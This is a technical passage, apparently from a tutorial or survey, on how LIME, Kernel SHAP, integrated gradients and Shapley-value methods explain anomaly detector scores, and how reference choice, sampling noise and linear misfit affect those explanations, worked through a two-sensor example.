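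In the second test they replaced a randomly chosen feature with noise, retrained the autoencoder and checked how prominently the noise appeared in the explanations. They used records of credit card fraud and simulated network attacks (the KDD Cup 1999 data), and compared Kernel SHAP with LIME within the same procedure. SHAP ranked the noise feature significantly lower than LIME did at every explanation size they tried. This favours SHAP if the noise feature has no influence on the other reconstructions. But an autoencoder cannot infer a random value from the other features, so it may reconstruct the noise badly. The noise would then add to the anomaly score, and a faithful explanation of the score should include it.

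Only the third test involves the score directly. For 400 anomalies from each dataset, Antwarg and colleagues replaced the explanation's top-ranked features with either their average values or their reconstructions. If the explanation is good, the score should fall. The table gives the average scores.

| Features changed | Credit cards: to averages | Credit cards: to reconstructions | KDD: to averages | KDD: to reconstructions |
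|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Worst-reconstructed feature only | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

SHAP does best in every column, and the researchers report that its advantage is statistically significant. On the credit card data, though, randomly chosen features reduce the anomaly score about 90 per cent as much as SHAP's do, and more than LIME's. On the network data, replacing features with their averages raised the score under every method. An average value can be inconsistent with the rest of the input, and the detector then scores the replacement as a new anomaly.

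Finally, the team gave experts at a car manufacturer explanations for the 114 most anomalous of 15,000 warranty claims, each with 1,000 features. In more than 85 per cent of these claims, the first one to three features in the explanation accounted for the anomaly. Four experts said in interviews that the explanations showed them clearly where to begin and helped more with complicated claims than with easy ones. They needed a day to get used to the display. No comparison group received other explanations or the residuals alone. The experts judged the explanations against their knowledge of warranty claims, so their approval does not show whether the explanations were faithful to the autoencoder.

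## Fitting LIME and SHAP to an anomaly score

LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the detector on altered copies of the flagged input and fit a linear surrogate to the resulting scores. Both work for anomaly detection without changes as long as the quantity to explain is a single number. An autoencoder outputs a vector, so *Locally Interpretable One-Class Anomaly Detection for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2021) fits LIME to the mean squared reconstruction error instead. The fraud detector in that study passes the reconstruction to a classifier, and the study uses separate LIME explainers for the autoencoder, the classifier and the two together.

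### Running LIME

1. Make neighbours of the flagged input. Ribeiro and colleagues switch off random selections of features, while other versions add random noise to the values. Idé and Abe use about 1,000 neighbours. The LIME software package defaults to 5,000 for tables and 1,000 for images.
2. Send each neighbour to the detector and record its score.
3. Give each neighbour a weight that falls with its distance from the flagged input.
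4. Pick a few features and fit the line. Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty drives weak slopes to zero, and then refit the chosen features by weighted least squares. For tables, the package keeps ten features unless the user asks for another number.
5. Read off the slopes. The package also returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in the neighbours' scores that the line reproduces. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the line does no better than a constant.

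### A straight line through a curved score

For the two-sensor detector, $R^2$ has an exact formula. Start from (3, 1), where the gap between the sensors is 2. Make each neighbour by adding independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to the two readings, and weight all neighbours equally. With $\eta=\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$, a neighbour's score is

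$$s=\frac{(2+\eta)^2}{2}=2+2\eta+\frac{\eta^2}{2}.$$

The middle term equals $2\varepsilon_1-2\varepsilon_2$, which a line can reproduce exactly. The last term is a parabola and has no correlation with the noise, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. The line can absorb only its average, $\sigma^2$. The slopes are therefore (2, −2) for every $\sigma$. Since $\eta$ has variance $2\sigma^2$, the linear term has variance $8\sigma^2$ and the parabola has variance $2\sigma^4$, so

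$$R^2=\frac{8\sigma^2}{8\sigma^2+2\sigma^4}=\frac{4}{4+\sigma^2}.$$

| Spread of neighbours, $\sigma$ | Slopes | $R^2$ | Surrogate's score for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −2) | 0.8 | 3 |
| 2 | (2, −2) | 0.5 | 6 |
| 4 | (2, −2) | 0.2 | 18 |

The detector's own score for (3, 1) is 2. Someone who reads only the slopes would see the same explanation in all three rows and might take the agreement for reliability. Lowering sensor 1 from 3 to 1 reduces the score to zero, but lowering it further raises the score again, back to 2 at (−1, 1). The reader would miss this minimum because the slopes imply that lowering sensor 1 always reduces the score.

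If the gap is $g$ instead of 2, the formula becomes $R^2=g^2/(g^2+\sigma^2)$, so a line fits gross anomalies better than marginal ones. At a perfectly normal input such as (5, 5), the gap is zero, so both slopes and $R^2$ are zero however close the neighbours are. Moving either sensor raises the score, but the zero slopes could suggest that the detector ignores both. The same happens with any smooth autoencoder at an input it reconstructs exactly, because the squared error is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and only the curvature is left.

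$R^2$ also depends on the neighbourhood. Weighting neighbours by closeness has the same effect as reducing their spread $\sigma$. With $\sigma=4$, weights of $\exp(-D^2/h^2)$ and a kernel width of $h=1.46$, the effective spread is 1, and $R^2$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 without new queries. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, object to fidelity measures because they depend heavily on how the explainer perturbs the input. An $R^2$ means little unless it is reported with the spread and kernel width.

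A second problem is that people usually compute fidelity on the instances used to train the surrogate, which is how Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) define it in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) point out in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, as far as they know, LIME implementations do not hold any neighbours back for validation, so a surrogate can overfit when there are few of them. Measuring fidelity on a fresh batch of neighbours solves this but requires more queries to the model.

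Han and colleagues show that eight common explainers, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, all approximate the model locally with a linear function. The explainers differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood has another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the same type could achieve over all inputs. For example, the tangent line at (3, 1) misses the two-sensor score by $(g-2)^2/2$, which is 0.02 at a gap of 2.2 but 8 at a gap of −2.

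The theorem does not apply to linear models, since one linear function fits them everywhere. This exception is of little use in anomaly detection, because a linear score that rises when a reading is too high must fall when the same reading is too low.

### LIME's default neighbourhood

For tabular data, the LIME package by default samples neighbours from across each feature's range in the training data, rather than around the flagged input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse this default in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME divides each feature into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data. To make a neighbour, it picks a quartile at random for each feature separately and draws a value from it. The surrogate's only inputs are whether each feature falls in the same quartile as it does in the flagged input. A neighbour's closeness weight depends only on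 how many features fall in a different quartile.

Two inputs whose values fall in the same quartile for every feature therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the resulting sample as more like a global neighbourhood than a local one, although the weights partly compensate for this.

Drawing each feature separately is a serious problem for a detector that checks whether features agree. Suppose normal readings of the two sensors are spread evenly between 0.5 and 3.5, so that 3 lies in the top quartile and 1 in the bottom one. With the package's default kernel width, the slopes at (3, 1) are 0.58 for each sensor, with an $R^2$ of about 0.17. At (3, 3), which the detector scores as perfectly normal, both slopes are still positive, at 0.17, and $R^2$ is about 0.01. They are positive because a reading in an outer quartile is, on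 average, further from a randomly drawn partner than a reading in a middle quartile is.

The problem is worse in tables with more features, because the default kernel width grows with the number of features and each mismatch then reduces a neighbour's weight by less. With 18 added features that have no effect on the score, the slopes for the two sensors become 0.39 at (3, 1) and 0.36 at (3, 3), so the anomaly and the normal input get almost the same explanation.

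Some of Garreau and von Luxburg's theorems are more encouraging, and they carry over to anomaly scores. A feature the model ignores gets a slope of zero, up to sampling noise. The explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations, so without feature selection, LIME's explanation of a reconstruction error is the sum of its explanations of the squared residuals. But the theorems assume that every value in the explained input lies within the range of the training data. Anomalies often violate that assumption, and Garreau and von Luxburg leave such inputs to future work.

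### Running Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP also fits a line, with composite inputs as the neighbours.

1. Choose a reference, or a background set of records to average over.
2. Draw sets $K$ of features to keep from the flagged input.
3. Score each composite input $c_K$. With a background set, fill in the removed features from each record in turn and average the scores.
4. Find the attributions that minimise

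$$\sum_{K}\pi(K)\Bigl(s(c_K)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in K}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(K)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|K|}\,|K|\,(d-|K|)} .$$

The weight $\pi(K)$, called the Shapley kernel, is infinite when $K$ is empty or contains every feature. The regression treats these two cases as constraints, requiring $\phi_0$ to equal the reference's score $s(r)$ and the attributions to add up to $s(x)-s(r)$. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting the regression over all sets gives exactly the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weights lead to other recognisable solutions, so the Shapley values result from this choice of weights.

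With two sensors, only two sets have finite weights, and each weight is 1/2. Keeping sensor 1 alone gives a score of 4.5, and keeping sensor 2 alone gives 0.5. The regression therefore minimises

$$\tfrac12(4.5-\phi_1)^2+\tfrac12(0.5-\phi_2)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_1+\phi_2=2 .$$

Without the constraint, the solution would be (4.5, 0.5), which sums to 5. The constraint requires a sum of 2, so each attribution drops by 1.5, which gives the Shapley values (3, −1).

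Treating the problem as a regression also reveals a misfit that the Shapley formula doesn't show. The Kernel SHAP surrogate predicts 3 for the composite (3, 0), which scores 4.5, and −1 for (0, 1), which scores 0.5, even though a reconstruction error can't be negative. LIME with equal weights on the same four composites finds the same slopes, but its linear fit misses every composite by 0.75, with an $R^2$ of 0.82. Kernel SHAP is exact at the reference and the flagged input but misses the other two composites by 1.5. Local accuracy is built into its regression, so it isn't evidence of a good fit elsewhere.

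SHAP's kernel is also less local than LIME's. With 20 features, a set that keeps one feature has a weight of 0.05, and a set that keeps ten has about one millionth. The weights are symmetric, so a composite with 19 values from the reference counts as much as one with 19 values from the flagged input.

### Queries per alert

The number of composites doubles with each extra feature.

| Features | Feature sets, $2^d$ | Queries with 100 background records |
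|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 100,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |
| 100 | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ | about $1.3\times10^{32}$ |

Beyond 15 or 20 features, sampling is the only option. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which covers financial forecasts, estimates the compute for Kernel SHAP as roughly the number of distinct sampled sets times the compute for one model run, which makes it easy to plan for. A background set multiplies this by the number of records it contains.

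In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S graphics processor to explain a credit model's output for 9,000 people, using 1,024 feature sets and 100 background records. This works out to just under ten seconds per explanation. At that rate, explaining 1,000 alarms a day from a detector would take nearly three hours. LIME usually queries the model fewer times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes per image for the Inception neural network.

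### Noise between runs

The explainer draws its neighbours at random, so a second run on the same input gives slightly different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned early on that LIME's explanations contain several sources of uncertainty. Slack and colleagues separate two of them with Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP, which attach an interval to every attribution and estimate how badly the surrogate fits. As the number of neighbours grows, the intervals shrink towards zero, but the misfit settles at a fixed level.

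For the two-sensor detector, for example, with Gaussian neighbours and $\sigma=2$, increasing the number of neighbours from 100 to 5,000 reduces the standard deviation of each slope between runs from about 0.5 to 0.07. The line still fits poorly, with $R^2$ near 0.5 in both cases.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbed inputs and checking whether they contained the attributions estimated from 10,000. On two tabular datasets and several sets of images, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained these attributions 91 to 97 per cent of the time for LIME and 88 to 98 per cent for Kernel SHAP. The "true" attributions in this test are those of the best-fitting line, so good coverage does not mean that the line describes the model.

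The coverage may also be worse for anomaly scores. The intervals assume that the surrogate's errors, after adjusting for the closeness weights, have the same variance everywhere. On a curved score, the errors grow with distance, and distant neighbours affect the slopes most. For the two-sensor detector with equally weighted Gaussian neighbours, the assumed standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt3$, so a nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the right slope only about 74 per cent of the time. Rerunning the explainer with new random seeds avoids the assumption.

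Slack and colleagues also estimate how many more queries an explanation needs. After a small first batch of $S$ neighbours, the number still required is

$$G=\frac{4s_S^2}{\bar\pi_S\,(W/q)^2}-S ,$$

where $s_S^2$ is the surrogate's weighted squared error on the batch, $\bar\pi_S$ is the average closeness weight, $W$ is the interval width the user wants and $q$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The worse the surrogate fits, the more queries it takes to pin down its slopes, and halving the width quadruples the total. On images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. These models output probabilities between 0 and 1. An anomaly score usually has no upper limit, so $W$ has to be set in proportion to the score of the flagged input.

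Drawing the background records at random adds another source of noise to Kernel SHAP. Hwang and colleagues kept the trained model and the input fixed and repeated each explanation with five random background sets of 100 records. For a transformer trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the feature most often ranked first kept that rank in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. The credit data had ten features, so the budget of 1,024 feature subsets covered every possible subset, and the disagreement must have come mostly from the background records. The overall distance between the attributions was small enough to hide this disagreement, because small changes can reorder features with similar attributions.

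The same can happen with two sensors. If the background records are normal readings spread evenly between 0.5 and 3.5, the exact Shapley values at (3, 1) are (1, 1). An estimate from 100 random records is typically about 0.09 too high for one sensor and 0.09 too low for the other, so each sensor ranks first in about half of the runs.

Hwang and colleagues summarised the background data by cluster centres, which made the runs agree much better. On the credit data, however, the top three features then often differed from those computed with the full training set, so repeatability alone is not enough. These experiments all used classifiers. The same mechanism applies to anomaly scores, but the percentages may differ, and *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) identifies the stability of SHAP explanations for autoencoders as a research gap.

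### Grouping features

An image has too many pixels to switch on and off one by one, so LIME divides it into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and gives each patch one value. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) applies LIME to an autoencoder's reconstruction error and compares it with a version of SHAP that assigns values to pixels without fixed superpixels.

Grouping causes an error that neither $R^2$ nor repeated runs can detect. If the two sensors are treated as one feature, the group's attribution is 2, the entire score. The surrogate then has only two points to fit, so it fits perfectly and has no sampling noise, but it contains no information about either sensor individually. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 20 superpixels, the number that Slack and colleagues use, the average patch covers about 2,500 pixels. The explanation would highlight the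 whole patch for a scratch ten pixels long. Some behaviour cannot be expressed in patches at all. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no combination of present and absent superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro.

Time series allow more ways to define the features. The LIME package treats every reading at every time step as a separate feature, so five sensors over 100 steps make 500 features, and the default sample size gives only ten neighbours per feature. Grouping each sensor's readings into one feature leaves five features with 32 possible subsets, few enough to score them all. The explanation then shows which sensor mattered but not when, while grouping by time window shows when but not which sensor.

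*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* recommends merging inputs whose dependence on each other rules out some combinations, which keeps the composites realistic. But for a detector that looks for broken relationships, merging the two sides of a relationship removes the detail an engineer needs.

### When exact Shapley values mislead

Exact Shapley values can rank features misleadingly, even when a detector has few enough features to score every set of them without grouping or sampling. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) includes among its examples a model with two binary features. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, yet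 its Shapley value is 0, while the second feature's is 0.25.

This happens because the first feature's contributions cancel. With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75, and fixing the first feature raises it to 1. If the second feature is already fixed, the average is 1.25, and fixing the first lowers it to 1. The two changes, +0.25 and −0.25, average to zero. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples with continuous models, so the effect does not depend on jumps or binary features.

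This problem applies directly to anomaly scores. For the square root of the two-sensor score, sensor 2 has a Shapley value of 0 at (3, 1), even though raising its reading to 3 would bring the score to zero. How often trained detectors produce such cancellations is unknown, since these examples were designed to show them.

The values are correct as shares of the change from the average output, so whether they are wrong is debatable. Létoffé and colleagues reject them because they want a feature to get zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features that fixes the output. Their alternative divides up a quantity that is 1 for any set of features that fixes the output and 0 for any other set. At (3, 1), neither reading alone fixes the two-sensor score, so each sensor gets 1/2. This treats the sensors alike, as the detector does, but the perfectly normal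 input (5, 5) also gets (1/2, 1/2). If every feature can always change the score, only the complete set fixes it, and all features share the credit equally. The alternative therefore seems better suited to classifiers, where a few features can often determine the class, than to continuous anomaly scores.

### What model-agnostic explainers offer

LIME and Kernel SHAP only need to query the detector, so they work on a vendor's closed detector and on one that includes decision trees, hand-written rules or other steps without useful gradients. They also cover the whole pipeline, including any scaling before the network and any smoothing after it, which an explanation of the network alone could miss. An operator who replaces one detector with another can keep the same explainer and compare the two detectors on equal terms.

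Their misfit and noise can also be measured with only extra queries. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) does this for fault detection in energy systems. It averages the surrogate's local $R^2$ over the test cases and repeats each LIME explanation ten times with new random seeds to measure the variance of the slopes. An engineer who received (2, −2) with an $R^2$ of 0.5 and a run-to-run deviation of 0.07 would know that the slopes are repeatable but miss half of the nearby variation in the score. The size of any feature groups should be reported with these numbers, since neither reflects it.

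A poor fit can also be a reason to change the surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces LIME's line with neural decision trees, which can bend where the model does. For the two-sensor detector, adding squares and a product to the regression is enough, because

$$s(x)=\frac{x_1^2}{2}+\frac{x_2^2}{2}-x_1x_2$$

and the fit becomes perfect at every spread. The price is that the explanation is no longer one number per sensor. The product term, which makes the detector compare the readings, belongs to both sensors, and any attribution has to divide it by some rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they include the methods that use a network's gradients and layers.

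## Choosing the values that replace removed features

One of these assumptions is the reference, the input whose values replace removed features. Tritscher and colleagues use two photographs to show why a reference is harder to choose for anomaly detection than for classification. Covering a dog with the average colours of a large photo collection leaves nothing for a classifier to recognise as a dog. Covering a bent wire in a picture of wire mesh with the average of the normal mesh pictures removes the bend, but it leaves a patch without proper mesh, which a detector may flag as a new defect.

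Most possible images do not show a dog, and very few show flawless wire mesh, so almost any replacement values remove evidence of a dog but add evidence of a fault in the mesh.

Composite inputs can therefore score higher than the anomaly itself. In the two-sensor detector, (3, 0) scores 4.5, while the anomaly scores 2. The Shapley values (3, −1) depend on that composite, although the sensors never produced it.

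### One anomaly, four explanations

The two-sensor detector gives a score of zero to any reference $(c,c)$, so its score offers no reason to prefer (0, 0) over (2, 2). The composites that keep one reading from (3, 1) score

$$s(3,c)=\frac{(3-c)^2}{2},\qquad s(c,1)=\frac{(c-1)^2}{2}.$$

Averaging over the two orders, as before, gives

$$\phi_1=\frac12\left[\frac{(3-c)^2}{2}+2-\frac{(c-1)^2}{2}\right]=\frac12\,\bigl[(4-2c)+2\bigr]=3-c .$$

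The two values must add up to 2, so $\phi_2=c-1$.

Integrated gradients give the same answer by another route. On the straight line from $(c,c)$ to (3, 1), the gap between the sensors grows steadily from 0 to 2, so at position $\alpha$ it is $2\alpha$. The gradient of the score there is $(2\alpha,-2\alpha)$, which averages (1, −1) over the path. Multiplying by the distance each reading travels gives

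$$\mathrm{IG}_1=(3-c)\cdot 1=3-c,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=(1-c)\cdot(-1)=c-1 .$$

| Reference | Score of (3, c) | Score of (c, 1) | Attribution | Sensor blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.5 | 0.5 | (3, −1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | both equally |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

All four attributions are calculated exactly and add up to the score. For each reference, the two methods agree perfectly, but this agreement is not evidence that the attributions are faithful, because the shared reference determines which sensor both methods favor.

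The sensors should have read (1, 1) if sensor 1 broke, and (3, 3) if sensor 2 broke. Choosing between these references therefore means deciding which sensor broke before running the explainer. An engineer who knows the true value from another source can use it to choose the reference, whereas someone who accepts a software default is guessing.

Adding a third sensor gives the detector itself some evidence about which sensor is faulty, but a bad reference can still hide that evidence. Suppose the detector reconstructs three readings as their mean $\bar x$ and the input is (3, 1, 1). The score is 2.67, and with reference $(c,c,c)$ both methods attribute $(x_i-c)(x_i-\bar x)$ to sensor $i$. For $c=1$ the attribution is (2.67, 0, 0). For $c=3$ it is (0, 1.33, 1.33), which splits the whole score between the two sensors that agree.

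### Zeros and the training mean

A vector of zeros needs no training data and gives the same explanation on every run. Its meaning depends on how the data were prepared. If every feature has been standardised, zero is the training mean. If the features were scaled to run from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest value seen in training. If a category is encoded as several yes-or-no columns, zeros in all of them mean that the record has no category, which may be a gross anomaly.

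A feature that already equals its reference value gets an importance of zero, whatever the detector does with it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this problem for photographs of skin cancer. Black is a common reference for images, but melanomas are often dark. A dark lesion differs little from a black reference, so integrated gradients give it almost no importance.

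The equivalent in a factory is a sensor that fails and reads zero. If the true value is 1 and sensor 1 fails, the input is (0, 1) and the score is 0.5. With zeros as the reference, the attribution is (0, 0.5), which assigns the entire score to the working sensor and none to the failed one.

The training mean at least reflects the data, and an operator needs to store only one vector. But an average of normal inputs may not be normal. A pump that is always either off or at full speed never runs at its average speed, and pictures of wire mesh average to a blur if the wires' positions vary. The attributions add up to $s(x)-s(r)$, so if the reference $r$ scores higher than the anomaly $x$, the total is negative and the attributions explain why the anomaly is less abnormal than the reference.

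The two-sensor detector avoids this problem because its normal inputs lie on a straight line, and so does their average. If normal readings are spread evenly between 0.5 and 3.5, the mean is (2, 2) and each sensor gets an attribution of 1. But if the machine had spent most of its time near 1 during training, the detector would have learned the same formula, while the mean would have been closer to (1, 1) and sensor 1 would have received most of the attribution.

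### The nearest normal input

A reference can also depend on the flagged input. *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) applies integrated gradients to a detector of device failures. It recommends choosing references from the training points that the detector classifies as normal with high confidence, and uses the one nearest to the anomaly. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) argues that any normal point gives some explanation, but a point from the nearest mode, or type of normal behaviour, gives the most efficient one. For a pump at full speed with a hot bearing, this means comparing it with other pumps at full speed, which seems more useful than comparing it with pumps that are off.

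For (3, 1), the nearest normal point in Euclidean distance is (2, 2), which is also the detector's reconstruction. The attribution is (1, 1), the same as the squared residuals. For every linear autoencoder, Shapley values and integrated gradients both reduce exactly to the squared residuals if the reference is the reconstruction, so there is no reason to query the detector to compute them.

*A general-purpose method* accepts either Euclidean distance or city-block distance, which adds up the differences in the separate features. For the two sensors, the city-block distance from (3, 1) to $(c,c)$ is $|3-c|+|1-c|$, which equals 2 for every $c$ between 1 and 3. The nearest training record could therefore be near (1, 1) or near (3, 3), depending only on the noise in the records, and the attribution could be anything from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

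A small change in the reference can change the diagnosis, although the same work proposes that it does not. The attributions change smoothly, but moving the reference from (1.9, 1.9) to (2.1, 2.1) changes them from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1), so an engineer who inspects the top-ranked sensor would inspect a different one. The Euclidean rule picks a reference right where the ranking switches.

Replacement values from a normal reference can also produce abnormal composites. Tritscher and colleagues replaced part of the bent-wire image with the same part of its nearest normal neighbour. The result was still clearly abnormal along the borders, where the wires of the two images did not meet. With two sensors, the composites (3, 2) and (2, 1) each score 0.5, 100 times the score of ordinary noise. On accounting data where Tritscher and colleagues knew which fields were suspicious, SHAP performed worse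 with nearest neighbours than with zeros or the mean.

Integrated gradients blend the reference gradually into the anomaly instead of pasting parts of one into the other. This avoids hard borders, but a half-blended image of two meshes may itself be abnormal.

### Averaging over many references

Kernel SHAP can average over a background set instead of relying on one reference. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining anomalies in industrial time series, estimates the value of a set $K$ of kept features as

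$$v(K)\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}s\bigl(x_K,\;r^{(m)}_{\bar K}\bigr),$$

where $r^{(1)},\dots,r^{(M)}$ are the background records and $\bar K$ is the set of removed features. The Shapley formula then uses $v(K)$ in place of the score of a single composite.

Averaging over normal records makes the attribution less dependent on any one record, but it can also hide how much the records disagree. In the two-sensor detector, the terms in $c^2$ cancel, so averaging over normal records $(c,c)$ gives exactly the same attribution as using their mean. For the evenly spread readings, the average is again (1, 1), but the attributions for individual records range from (2.5, −0.5) to (−0.5, 2.5). An engineer could see from this spread that the evidence does not favour either sensor, and an explainer that scores each record separately can report it without extra queries.

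*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* replaces the random background set with the 100 training samples most similar to the anomaly. Its detectors flag readings that differ too much from a forecast based on the previous 48 time steps. The method has three parts:

1. Train a random forest to estimate how important each input is overall.
2. Compare the anomaly with every training sample by cosine similarity, giving important inputs more weight.
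3. Run a version of SHAP with the 100 best matches as the background set.

This reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38 per cent on average across ten models, five datasets and five explanation techniques. As with zeros, explanations can be repeatable without being faithful.

The similarity measure, cosine similarity, also has a weakness because it compares only the directions of vectors, not their lengths. All normal inputs $(c,c)$ with positive $c$ point in the same direction, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) are equally similar to (3, 1), however the two sensors are weighted. As with city-block distance, noise in the records would determine which ones enter the background set.

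### Sampling removed features from what the others imply

Composites become abnormal because the replacement values are inconsistent with the values that the explainer kept. Sampling the removed features conditionally on the kept ones addresses this mismatch. For example, if two sensors normally give similar readings and sensor 1 reads 3, a plausible replacement for sensor 2 is also about 3.

For most detectors, nobody knows the conditional distribution. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, found a case in which one can calculate it exactly. Principal component analysis, or PCA, has a probabilistic version in which normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix

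$$C=\sigma^2 I+WW^{\mathsf T}.$$

The columns of $W$ hold the principal components, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For data centred on zero, the removed features then have a Gaussian distribution given the kept ones, with mean and covariance

$$m=C_{\bar K K}C_K^{-1}x_K,\qquad V=C_{\bar K}-C_{\bar K K}C_K^{-1}C_{\bar K K}^{\mathsf T}.$$

The subscripts pick out the rows and columns for the removed features $\bar K$ and the kept features $K$. The reconstruction error is a quadratic function of the input, $s(x)=x^{\mathsf T}(I-B)x$, where $B$ is the matrix that turns an input into its reconstruction. Its expected value therefore has a closed form. Leaving out a constant factor,

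$$v(K)=s(x_K,m)+\operatorname{Tr}\bigl[(I-B)_{\bar K}\,V\bigr].$$

The first term is the score after filling in the most plausible values, and the second allows for the uncertainty about them. Everything in the formula comes from the fitted model, so the explainer needs no training data. Even with exact values for each set of features, there are $2^d$ sets to evaluate, so Takeishi averages over randomly drawn orders of the features.

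In the two-sensor case, suppose that both sensors have mean $\mu$ and that their normal readings have correlation $\rho$. The single reference $(\mu,\mu)$ would give attributions that differ by $4-2\mu$. With conditional sampling, they differ by

$$\phi_1-\phi_2=(1-\rho)^2(4-2\mu).$$

For $\rho=0.99$, only one ten-thousandth of the difference remains. Apart from a small correction for noise, the attribution is (1, 1) regardless of the mean.

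Takeishi tested the method on the specifications of cars and trucks released in 2004. He fitted PCA with eight components to 300 vehicles with 11 features each. In 87 other vehicles, he then replaced one feature at a time with its maximum in the test data, which made 957 trials, and repeated the test with minimum values. The table shows how often the altered feature ranked first or in the top three.

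| Explanation | Maximum: first | Maximum: top three | Minimum: first | Minimum: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residuals | 31.6% | 60.5% | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% | 48.4% | 71.0% |

The Shapley values did clearly better than the residuals, though they still ranked the wrong feature first in about half of the trials. In one trial, Takeishi altered a vehicle's weight, but the largest residual was for its engine size. On ten other anomaly detection datasets, the true causes were unknown, so he could only compare the two explanations. Their typical correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.98 and exceeded 0.9 on four datasets, so residuals often contain much the same information as Shapley values.

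Takeishi considers the extension to non-linear models challenging because their conditional distributions are hard to obtain. Estimating them from matching records is difficult because an anomaly may have no matching records except itself, a problem Sundararajan and Najmi found with rare values. A more basic doubt is whether a model of normal data can predict what sensor 2 should read when sensor 1 reads 30, if its training data contain no reading above 3.5.

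### Replacement values that minimise the score

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, use the detector itself to find replacement values. A characteristic function is the rule that assigns a value to each set of players in a game, or here to each set of kept features. Theirs is the lowest score that the detector can give near the anomaly while the kept features stay fixed:

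$$v(K)=\min_{y}\ s(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_K=x_K,\ \ y\ \text{near}\ x .$$

When removed features are replaced with the values that minimize the anomaly score, the score is low if the kept readings can belong to a normal input. If no replacement makes the input normal, the fault must already show in the kept readings. Removing a feature can no longer raise the score, because its original value is always one of the possible replacements.

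For (3, 1), keeping either sensor's reading fixed allows the other to change to the same value, which brings the score to zero. Only both readings together have a positive value, so the attribution is (1, 1), without anyone choosing a reference. With three sensors and the input (3, 1, 1), sensors 2 and 3 agree with each other but not with sensor 1. The attribution is (1.56, 0.56, 0.56), which assigns most of the total to sensor 1.

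Because "near" is hard to define in advance for a given detector, Takeishi and Kawahara replace the fixed neighbourhood with a penalty on the distance from the original values. They report that the results were not sensitive to $\gamma$, which controls the size of the penalty.

The search also takes a lot of computing, since every set of features needs its own minimisation. Their shortcut runs only $d+1$ searches, one with no feature fixed and one with each single feature fixed. For a larger set, it averages the replacement values from the relevant searches. For the two sensors, with the penalty ignored, sensor 2 moves to 2 when neither reading is fixed and to 3 when sensor 1 is fixed. The shortcut fills in 2.5, which leaves a score of 0.125 instead of zero. On a breast cancer dataset with nine features, it cut the time per explanation from 278–1,070 seconds to 7–18 seconds, depending on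 the detector, with similar accuracy.

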